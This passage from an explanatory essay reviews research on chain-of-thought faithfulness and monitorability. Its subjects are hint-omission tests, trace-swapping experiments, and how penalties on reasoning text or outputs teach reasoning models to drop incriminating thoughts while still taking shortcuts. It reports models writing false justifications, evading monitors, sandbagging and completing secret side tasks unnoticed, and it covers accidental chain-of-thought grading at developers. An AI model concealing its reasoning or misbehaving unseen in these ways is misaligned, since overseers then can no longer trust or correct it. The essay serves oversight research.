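- One component writes a rationale and another answers from the rationale alone, with probability $p(t\mid z)\,p(y\mid t)$. Researchers call this a pipeline. The question can influence the answer only through the text, so an edit to the text can easily change the answer.
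- One model writes the rationale and then answers with both the question and the rationale in view, with probability $p(t\mid z)\,p(y\mid z,t)$. A chain of thought works this way. An edit may or may not change the answer, since the model can also work from the question directly.

*CASE* (2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if the question influences the answer only through the text, meaning $p(y\mid z,t)=p(y\mid t)$. A pipeline meets this definition by design, but its rationale may still omit the real reasons. If the first component opens every rationale for "yes" with the same phrase, the second can learn to answer from that phrase alone. In a single model, hiding the question after the rationale is written doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because, as *CASE* points out, the model computed its internal states at the rationale's positions while the question was still visible. The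 same kind of leak let a two-layer transformer attend to "superb" while using information from "spielberg".

Suppose a model that sees both the question and the rationale answers "yes" when the margin $m=aq+br$ is positive. Here $q$ is the answer it works out directly from the question and $r$ is the answer it reads in the rationale, each 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Let $b=1$, and let both $q$ and $r$ start at 1. With $a=2$, reversing the rationale lowers the margin from 3 to 1, and the answer stays "yes". With $a=0.5$, the margin falls from 1.5 to −0.5, and the answer flips. The rationale has the same influence in both cases, since reversing it lowers the margin by 2. So if an answer stays the same after an edit, the model didn't need that piece of text to reach it, but the text may still have affected the margin.

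Training on rationales can also change answers through shared weights, as in the pneumonia example, even if the answer comes first.

### Training on written reasons

The standard data set for this kind of training is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds written explanations to about 570,000 sentence pairs of the kind that Stacey and colleagues used. According to *NILE* (2020), each explanation had to use the words its annotator had highlighted. Camburu and colleagues trained models on the explanations and had them write their own at test time. They hoped this would produce full-sentence justifications and improve the models' answers on data from other sources.

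*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) studies models that generate both a label and a rationale, and tests whether the two depend on the input in similar ways. One test adds noise to the input and checks whether labels and rationales get worse together. Another checks whether the same input words matter to both. A faithful rationale should pass, but passing doesn't show that the rationale influenced the label. A model that generates its label before its rationale could pass both tests because the two draw on the same internal features.

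Training on rationales might still teach a model to avoid shortcuts. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this on e-SNLI and a set of commonsense questions. They trained six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, and compared each with a version trained only on labels. The models wrote the rationale after the label because earlier work had found that this order gave better answers. Training on rationales could therefore affect the answers only through the shared weights.

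In the sentence pairs, the word "sleeping" predicts contradiction, and high word overlap between the two sentences predicts entailment. The researchers collected test examples where such features predict the wrong label and others where they predict the right one. A smaller accuracy gap between the two groups suggests less reliance on shortcuts. They also used HANS, the test set where simple syntactic rules fail.

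With few training examples, rationales made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust on the sentence pairs. With many examples, some measures of robustness got worse for every model except the larger BART. The T5 models did worse on HANS at every training size, but the gap between easy and hard examples shrank for the larger T5 once it had at least 5,000 examples. On the commonsense questions, the large BART and GPT-2 models generally improved, while the smaller ones and both T5 models tended to become less robust with the full training set of 7,598 examples.

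A loss on the rationale can change which features a model uses even when the rationale doesn't affect the answer at test time. But the change was often toward the wrong features. The loss doesn't require the model to base its answer on the reasons in the text, so the model can learn to write them as a separate skill.

### Reasoning traces from the wrong problem

When the rationale comes before the answer, its content might matter much more. One way to test this is to train models on reasoning unrelated to the problem.

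In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, as it added grid cells to its list of candidates and removed them. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step of the traces the trained model wrote.

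The researchers then shuffled the traces among the training problems, so each maze kept its own correct path but came with a different maze's search trace. They trained separate models on Wilson mazes, which have no loops, and on cave-like Searchformer mazes, which can have loops. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which the model found a correct path, not necessarily the shortest one.

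| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer mazes, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer mazes, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

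Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes much better, although none of their traces were valid. Models trained on Wilson mazes without traces did far worse. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell and then rose again as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that whether the traces are consistent matters more to accuracy than whether they are correct.

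They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the solution, not the trace. The model trained on Searchformer mazes with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on such mazes, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Co-author Kambhampati and his group argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that people should not read such traces as a record of thinking.

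A later paper by a team that again included Kambhampati, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), found a limit to the maze result. The team trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic word problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. The quantities each answer depends on are known from how the problem is generated, so a program can check these traces too. Besides swapping traces, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the remaining sentences intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

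| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Models trained on swapped traces scored 82%, below the 88% scored with no traces. Short problems account for most of both scores, and the model can solve those without writing anything useful. Long calculations in this task need a trace that belongs to the problem. On problems with 15 or more operations, models trained on swapped traces did little better than always answering zero, while the model trained on valid traces still solved more than half of the hardest ones.

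It isn't clear why swapped traces helped so much in the mazes. A transformer can do useful computation at the position of an irrelevant word because it can still attend to the maze, and this may help more with finding a path than with a long chain of arithmetic. The model can also do some of the computation while writing the answer, which is a long sequence of moves, but this can't be the full explanation because the model without traces wrote the same kind of answer and mostly failed.

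A trace can help a model produce an answer without being a valid explanation of it. The shuffled traces still contain the right names and numbers, but a person can't follow them, and no trace from the shuffled-trace models passed the checker. Even so, the model with 30% of sentences shuffled solved 43.5% of the problems with 20 operations, compared with 18.0% for the model without traces. The model trained only on valid traces also gave invalid traces with correct answers as the questions got harder. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, and in about half of those traces, a reader could find the errors only by checking them against the problem.

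Experiments on pretrained language models mostly use traces that contain errors but still concern the right question. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found that models trained on incorrect traces answered questions as well as or better than models trained on correct ones. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that disrupting the structure of long traces did much more harm than training on wrong content. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that traces ending in wrong answers remain competitive as training data. These are weaker tests than swapping, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer can still consist mostly of good steps.

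A model's answers can also improve while its explanations get worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on another model's reasoning about medical questions. The trained model's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 86.8%, but the share of its reasoning steps that contained an error also rose, from 31.5% to 37.9%. A separate language model judged the steps, and the paper reports that errors still increased overall when the judge couldn't see the answer.

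These experiments test what a model can learn from, and none shows whether a model trained on good reasoning uses the reasoning it writes. A maze model trained on correct traces might depend heavily on the traces it writes, even though another model learned to manage without correct ones.

### Editing the chain of thought

Researchers test whether a trained model uses its written rationale by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. They found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

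Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a stricter version. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, for example by changing a number or inserting a confident claim that a wrong option was right, and deleted everything after it. The model then had to continue from the corrupted step. It could give a wrong answer, point out the error and recover, or reach the right answer without mentioning the error.

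Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, ended with a wrong answer in a larger share of cases on harder tasks. The share was 3.9% on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's normal accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, while a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed the errors less often.

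Jia and Mu ran matched comparisons because the arithmetic questions had received different kinds of corruption from the others. Verbal corruptions led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while numerical ones did so in 64.5% of cases on the multistep arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the explained variation to task difficulty. But verbal corruptions led to wrong answers in only 18.6% to 24.2% of cases on three calculation tasks, including multistep arithmetic, so the kind of corruption also seems to matter a lot on hard arithmetic.

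In 94.5% of the GSM8K cases, the model reached the right answer without commenting on the corrupted step. Jia and Mu interpret this as the model ignoring its written reasoning on easy tasks. Their interpretation is stronger than the test supports, because the model wrote new text after the corrupted step and could redo the calculation there. The test shows that one wrong step rarely changes the answer on easy questions, but the model may still need the text as a whole. On harder questions, a wrong answer may also mean that the model accepts confident claims too readily.

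Cutting the reasoning off avoids the first problem. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the internal activations up to each point. Finally, they gave the unfinished text to a separate language model, the monitor, to see whether it already indicated an answer.

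On MMLU, forced answers and probes often gave the final answer from the beginning of the reasoning, long before the monitor could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The researchers measured the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the monitor's did, where zero means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions the monitor reading its text lagged behind the probe.

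Stopping when the probe was confident removed up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on the easier questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer. Part of the gap may exist because the monitor was told to give no answer unless the text supported one. A model that leans towards an answer early can also use the rest of its text to check it. Written changes of mind occurred mostly in responses where the probe showed large shifts too.

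Some models depend on their written reasoning more than others, even on the same questions. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could read the final answer to MMLU questions earlier in the reasoning of larger models. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy started near chance and rose mainly in the second half of the reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that cutting the text at a step that seemed made up preserved or improved the answer more often than cutting it at a comparable step of the same response.

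### Planting a hint

The edits test whether the text affects the answer, but not whether the text reveals what else affected the answer. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, it might need its written arithmetic to reach an answer but not mention that it chose the method because of a remark in the prompt.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options, such as an answer key in the question's metadata. When adding the hint changed the model's answer, which is strong evidence that the model relied on it, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in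 39%.

Earlier in 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* by Chua and Evans had reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1 on a similar test and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2026. He suggests three reasons why his result differs from that of Chen and colleagues: his hints were more explicit, the model may have received updates, and his judge used a broader definition of a mention.

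Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model and averaged over hints, with no clear relation to model size. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, from 35.5% when the hint claimed that the model had given the same answer before to 79.4% when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

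The choice of judge matters almost as much. On the same 10,276 responses, one automatic judge found acknowledgement in 69.7% and another in 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two judges gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A percentage from one of these studies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hint and the judge. Young also counted every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint, although some would have happened by chance.

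A rationale can also mention a hint without saying the hint decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) instead checks whether the text states an intention to adapt the response to the cue. Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on ordinary prompts, using pairs of questions that logically need opposite answers. A model can give both questions the same answer and justify each with a different argument.

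### When the answer has to go through the text

These omissions may be possible only because the hints are simple. Copying an answer from the metadata takes almost no computation, so the model can do it without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a hint is too hard for a model to work out without writing, using it leaves a visible trace.

The architecture gives some support to this argument. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only upward through them. A calculation with more dependent steps than the layers can carry out has to put an intermediate result into a token and read it back. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate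 step, and calculate upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a related measure and find that this depth has grown slowly in open-weight models in recent years. They warn that some changes of architecture could make chains of thought much less useful for monitoring.

A limit on depth means that some information has to pass through the text, but people may not be able to understand it. The partly shuffled arithmetic traces, for example, were useful but unreadable. So Kambhampati's group is right that useful text need not mean what it seems to mean, and Emmons and colleagues are also right that a model may need the text to reach a hard answer.

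Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment of Emmons and colleagues on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered 60 science questions that it could usually get right. A simple hint gave a wrong answer in the metadata, and a complex hint gave a rule that the model had to use to calculate the wrong answer. The researchers measured how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint.

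With simple hints, this excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints but almost always mentioned them. The largest excess with complex hints was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex hint from the other models.

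The experiment can't separate two possible explanations for the drop. A model may be unable to work out the complex hint silently, or it may be less willing to follow a hint once it has reasoned about it in writing. Dhoot and colleagues therefore also measured necessity directly, as a model's accuracy at working out a hint with a chain of thought minus its accuracy when it had to answer at once. They used five kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty.

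Most models could solve the logic puzzles without writing out their reasoning, but GPT-OSS-120B could not. Most models did need to write out the calculation when multiplying large numbers. Doing so raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. How much the same written calculation matters can therefore depend on the model.

The models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to. For every pair of model and puzzle type, the model followed a hint without mentioning it in at most 30% of cases. This is good news for anyone who reads chains of thought today, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that this openness could disappear if training rewards a model for evading a monitor.

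A text-targeted penalty also acts on the mechanism if the model can't find the answer after changing what it writes, because changing the text then changes the calculation. If the model can still find the answer, it can comply cosmetically with little loss of accuracy. A penalty that stopped models from writing out long multiplications would take away a calculation that most of these 11 models need, but Claude Opus 4.8 could comply and lose little accuracy.

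## What happens when a reasoning model is penalised for what its chain of thought says?

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes this as a search for chains of thought that make a high-reward answer more probable. The grader usually scores only the answer, or the action if the model is writing code or using a computer. But a developer can also add a text-targeted penalty, which subtracts points when the reasoning text contains something unwanted, such as a plan to cheat. How this penalty affects the model's actions depends on how reinforcement learning divides the credit for a score between the text and the action.

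### Credit for the text and credit for the action

For a task $x$, the model first writes reasoning text $c$ with probability $\pi(c\mid x)$, then takes an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid x,c)$. The same weights $\theta$ determine both probabilities. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, raise the probability of everything the model wrote in an attempt that scored well and lower it for an attempt that scored badly. These methods use only the score, without differentiating the grader, so the grader can be a program that runs tests or another language model with a list of instructions.

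The expected reward is the sum of $\pi(c\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,c)\,R$ over all texts and actions. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[R]=\mathbb E\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(c\mid x)\big]+\mathbb E\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid x,c)\big].$$

The first term trains the writing and the second trains the action. Now subtract a penalty $P(c)$ that depends only on the text. Its contribution to the second term is $-\mathbb E[P(c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid x,c)]$. But for any given text,

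$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid x,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid x,c)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi(a\mid x,c)=\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are. $P(c)$ is the same for every action that might follow the text, so it only multiplies this zero. A single penalised attempt does make its own action less likely, but over many attempts with the same text these changes cancel. (Practical algorithms clip and rescale the updates, so there the cancellation is only approximate.)

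The remaining term, $-\mathbb E[P(c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(c\mid x)]$, trains the model to write differently. The action can still change in two ways. A model that relies on its written reasoning may act differently after writing something else. And because the weights are shared, an update that makes a sentence less likely can also change how the model acts after any given text, as the shared weight did in the pneumonia example. The developer controls neither effect, because the penalty doesn't depend on the action.

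### Same mentions, different behaviour

Suppose a coding model mentions a forbidden shortcut in 80% of its runs and takes it in 90% of those. In the other runs, it takes the shortcut 10% of the time. The overall rate is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$. If a penalty removes every mention and the model still takes the shortcut in 10% of runs without a mention, the overall rate falls to 10%.

A second model mentions the shortcut just as often, but takes it in 70% of the runs where it doesn't mention it. Removing the mentions only lowers its overall rate of taking the shortcut from 86% to 70%.

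| Shortcut rate without a mention | Shortcuts per 100 runs, before | Of these, unmentioned | Shortcuts per 100 runs, after (all unmentioned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74 | 2 | 10 |
| 70% | 86 | 14 | 70 |

Anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning is worse off in both cases. Even with the first model, a reader would miss 10 shortcuts instead of 2, although the total number of shortcuts falls a lot.

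The penalty also removes mentions most easily when removing them changes behaviour least. Suppose the shortcut earns an extra task reward $\Delta$. For the first model, mentioning the shortcut raises the chance of taking it from 10% to 90%, which adds $0.8\Delta$ to the expected reward, so the penalty must exceed $0.8\Delta$ before omitting the mention gives a higher total reward. For the second model, a mention adds only $0.2\Delta$, so any penalty above $0.2\Delta$ is enough.

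The rate may not stay at 10% either, because the task reward still favours the shortcut and now acts on runs without mentions. If the first model's shortcut rate in such runs is $q=1/(1+e^{-h})$, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to $h$ is $\Delta\,q(1-q)$ times the share of runs without a mention. That is $0.018\Delta$ before the penalty, when only a fifth of runs have no mention, and $0.09\Delta$ afterwards, when no runs have one. The model therefore learns the unmentioned shortcut five times as fast once the mentions are removed. With a step size of $1/\Delta$, the shortcut rate passes 50% after 14 steps.

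A developer who wants to predict the effect of a penalty should compare runs on the same task. Suppose that 80% of tasks are hard, and that a second model always mentions the shortcut on hard tasks and never on easy ones. If it takes the shortcut on 90% of the hard tasks and 10% of the easy ones, its totals match those of the first model. But the 10% rate now comes only from easy tasks, so a ban on mentions could leave the rate on hard tasks at 90%.

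Baker and colleagues showed that a reasoning model penalised during training for thinking about misbehaviour could learn to leave out the incriminating thoughts and still misbehave.

### When the grader sees only the output

The obvious precaution is to hide the reasoning from the grader and score only what comes after it. This protects the text less than one might expect. Take a penalty $Q(a)$ that depends only on the output. Neither term of the gradient vanishes now, and the first one becomes

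$$-\mathbb E\big[\bar Q(c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(c\mid x)\big],\qquad \bar Q(c)=\mathbb E\big[Q(a)\mid x,c\big].$$

A penalty of $\bar Q(c)$ on the text would give the same gradient, so a text becomes less likely in proportion to how often a penalised output follows it.

Rewarding or penalising a model's output also changes the reasoning that precedes it. This is usually welcome, since it is how a reward on answers teaches a model to reason well. It becomes a problem when the penalty falls on a statement about the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Suppose a coding model finishes each job with a report to the user, and graders take off one point if the report mentions a shortcut. If the report mentions it in 60% of the runs where the reasoning did and in 5% of the others, the average penalty is 0.6 points when the reasoning mentions the shortcut and 0.05 when it doesn't. Training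 therefore makes mentions in the reasoning rarer, even though the graders never read the reasoning.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this conditional spillover. It also describes parametric spillover, in which training on the output generalises to the chain of thought because the same weights produce both. In the paper's example, penalising the model for mentioning cheating in its output also suppresses discussion of cheating in its chain of thought, but the model continues to cheat.

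A developer could block conditional spillover by applying the output penalty only to the words of the output, which drops the first term of the gradient. But the penalty would then no longer train the model to reason in ways that improve its output, and parametric spillover would remain.

Parametric spillover can easily occur in language models because their reasoning and their answers are both ordinary text. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview notes that the model's messages to users occasionally contain text resembling its private reasoning. Training the model to make those messages pleasant for users may also make its private reasoning more user-friendly and less likely to include things the model has been told to keep secret.

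Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, thinks this effect is large. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), he guesses that Anthropic's models write out noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that indirect pressure of this kind is a major reason. He also expects pressure on the text to mostly affect whether a model writes down reasoning it could do silently, rather than how much it can do silently. If he is right, the text remains informative about hard calculations but becomes less informative about simple decisions, such as whether to take a shortcut.

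However, a model's failure to mention a shortcut does not prove that training put pressure on its chain of thought. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed a planted hint. The models often wrote a false justification for the answer and left out the shortcut. The reward depended only on the wrong answer, so any text that led to it was acceptable.

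### Rules against grading the text

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described the chance to monitor reasoning text as valuable but possibly fragile. It recommended that developers of the most advanced models consider how their development decisions affect it. One of its reasons for optimism, which fits the derivation above, is that a chain of thought can contain information that training rewards the output for not displaying, such as an intention to misbehave. Spillover weakens this reason for optimism, and grading the chain of thought directly weakens it more.

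Results like those of Baker and colleagues led OpenAI to adopt its policy against directly grading chains of thought while training reasoning models. Anthropic has a similar practice. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to its Claude Opus 4.5 system card (the document that reports a model's tests and risks) to clarify that it was still not training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

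Both companies have broken these rules by accident. Anthropic disclosed in its report on Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The episodes involved operating a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the code included preference models, which score text by how much people would like it. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning much, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

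Redwood Research lists an earlier mistake of this kind in the training of Opus 4.6. It exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

The Mythos Preview report describes a second exception. For supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, Anthropic had screened some of the transcripts with filters that could read the chain of thought. A filter based only on the reasoning would have the same limitation as $P(c)$. It would remove transcripts with bad-looking reasoning, but in the ones it kept, each kind of reasoning would lead to each action as often as before.

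Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly having avoided such mistakes. Soon afterwards, in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. A new automated system had found the errors. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI kept its policy and announced on 8 May that it was improving its real-time detection of such grading and its internal checks (OpenAI, 2026).

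Large errors of this kind are easy to find by inspection. Redwood Research suggests that reading the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes would probably have been enough to catch the problem. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that such a sample would include none of them is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. With 0.01% affected, the same audit would find the problem at most 1% of the time. A better test for small leaks is to change only the reasoning text in a finished episode and see whether the reward changes. The same method can show whether a classifier relies on a particular feature.

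### Looking for damage

OpenAI's investigation found no clear loss of monitorability, which OpenAI had earlier defined as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as deception. The reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), after OpenAI had shared an early draft and added information he asked for.

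The two main pieces of evidence the review examines are that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found this score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

This rules out a large effect on whatever the score measures, but a rare kind of statement could still have disappeared. The reviewer imagines a model that mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the graded episodes, and a grader that penalises it only in those episodes. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of episodes, so the penalty would apply to 1.5 episodes in 100,000. (The review mistakenly gives 1.5 in 10,000.) Over a long training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal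 while its average monitorability stayed the same.

Whether such weak pressure matters depends on how much training there was. The penalty enters the policy gradient linearly, so a slight influence over many episodes should have about the same effect as a strong influence over few. The reviewer supposes, for illustration, that the training run covered 10 trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were affected and the reasoning swayed the grader in up to 1% of those cases, the text was under pressure for the equivalent of up to 1.5 billion tokens. This may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly training degrades a chain of thought.

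OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately graded chains of thought, and all but one of them applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any released model had. The text properties it measured did not change. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the text sounds, but thinks that mentions of rare, undesirable goals could change much faster under the same pressure.

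He judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news had caused him. He saw perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress mentions of goals like gaining power, or other worrying content. Even then, a model that set out to do damage would probably still reveal it in its reasoning. The greater loss would be early evidence of bad goals.

That seems a fair reading, though it relies on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer himself says the published evidence would not convince someone who assumed the company had reported selectively.

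He also warns against focusing only on accidental grading. Developers train some new models on outputs from older ones, so a habit of leaving things out can pass from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview learned early on from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A penalty that a developer dropped several models ago may therefore still influence what a current model writes.

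### Newer models are harder to monitor

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to degrade monitorability meaningfully. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly while being easier to monitor, but it needed more compute, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". In 2026, OpenAI added monitorability results to the system cards of several older models and released datasets and code so that other developers could run many of the same tests.

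OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could evade the monitors while underperforming on purpose, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, and reports that it breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol overall.

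Mythos Preview shows a smaller change in the same direction. On a test where a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Anthropic's earlier models almost never succeeded when they reasoned at length, while Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases. A training error let graders see Mythos Preview's reasoning in 8% of episodes, but this may not explain the change, since Opus 4.6 had the same error in its training and did not show this ability.

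Grading is only one of several possible reasons a model's chain of thought becomes harder to monitor. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study from November, measured monitorability indirectly by tracking how well a model solves problems without writing anything and how well it can control its chain of thought on request. Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

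Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once and can therefore do more steps before it writes anything. Rules about graders would not stop other companies from taking this technique further, perhaps until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried more about Astra setting a precedent for this than about Astra itself.

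Access to the reasoning can even make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor missed more. The institute notes that models from the same family may share blind spots. A monitor might also abandon a correct suspicion after reading a plausible rationale, much as a plausible but unfaithful explanation could mislead Jacovi and Goldberg's judge.

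### Reasons to train the text anyway

Some penalty on the chain of thought may still be justified if a product shows it to users, because dangerous instructions there can do the same harm as in the answer. Developers can often avoid this penalty by showing a summary instead. If a model with separate weights writes the summary, a penalty on the summary changes only that model. This separation helps here, unlike in the pneumonia example, because the developers want the reasoning to stay as it is.

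Developers may also penalise a chain of thought for being hard to read. A reward on answers gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable, and some models already leave out articles and other small words. A monitor can't use text that it can't follow. Like other penalties on the text, this one has no direct effect on the model's actions, but here the developer only wants to change the writing. The risk is that a language model grading clarity may also mark down a clearly written plan to cheat, which would penalise the content. A developer can check for this by having the grader score pairs of equally clear texts that differ only in whether they mention such a plan.

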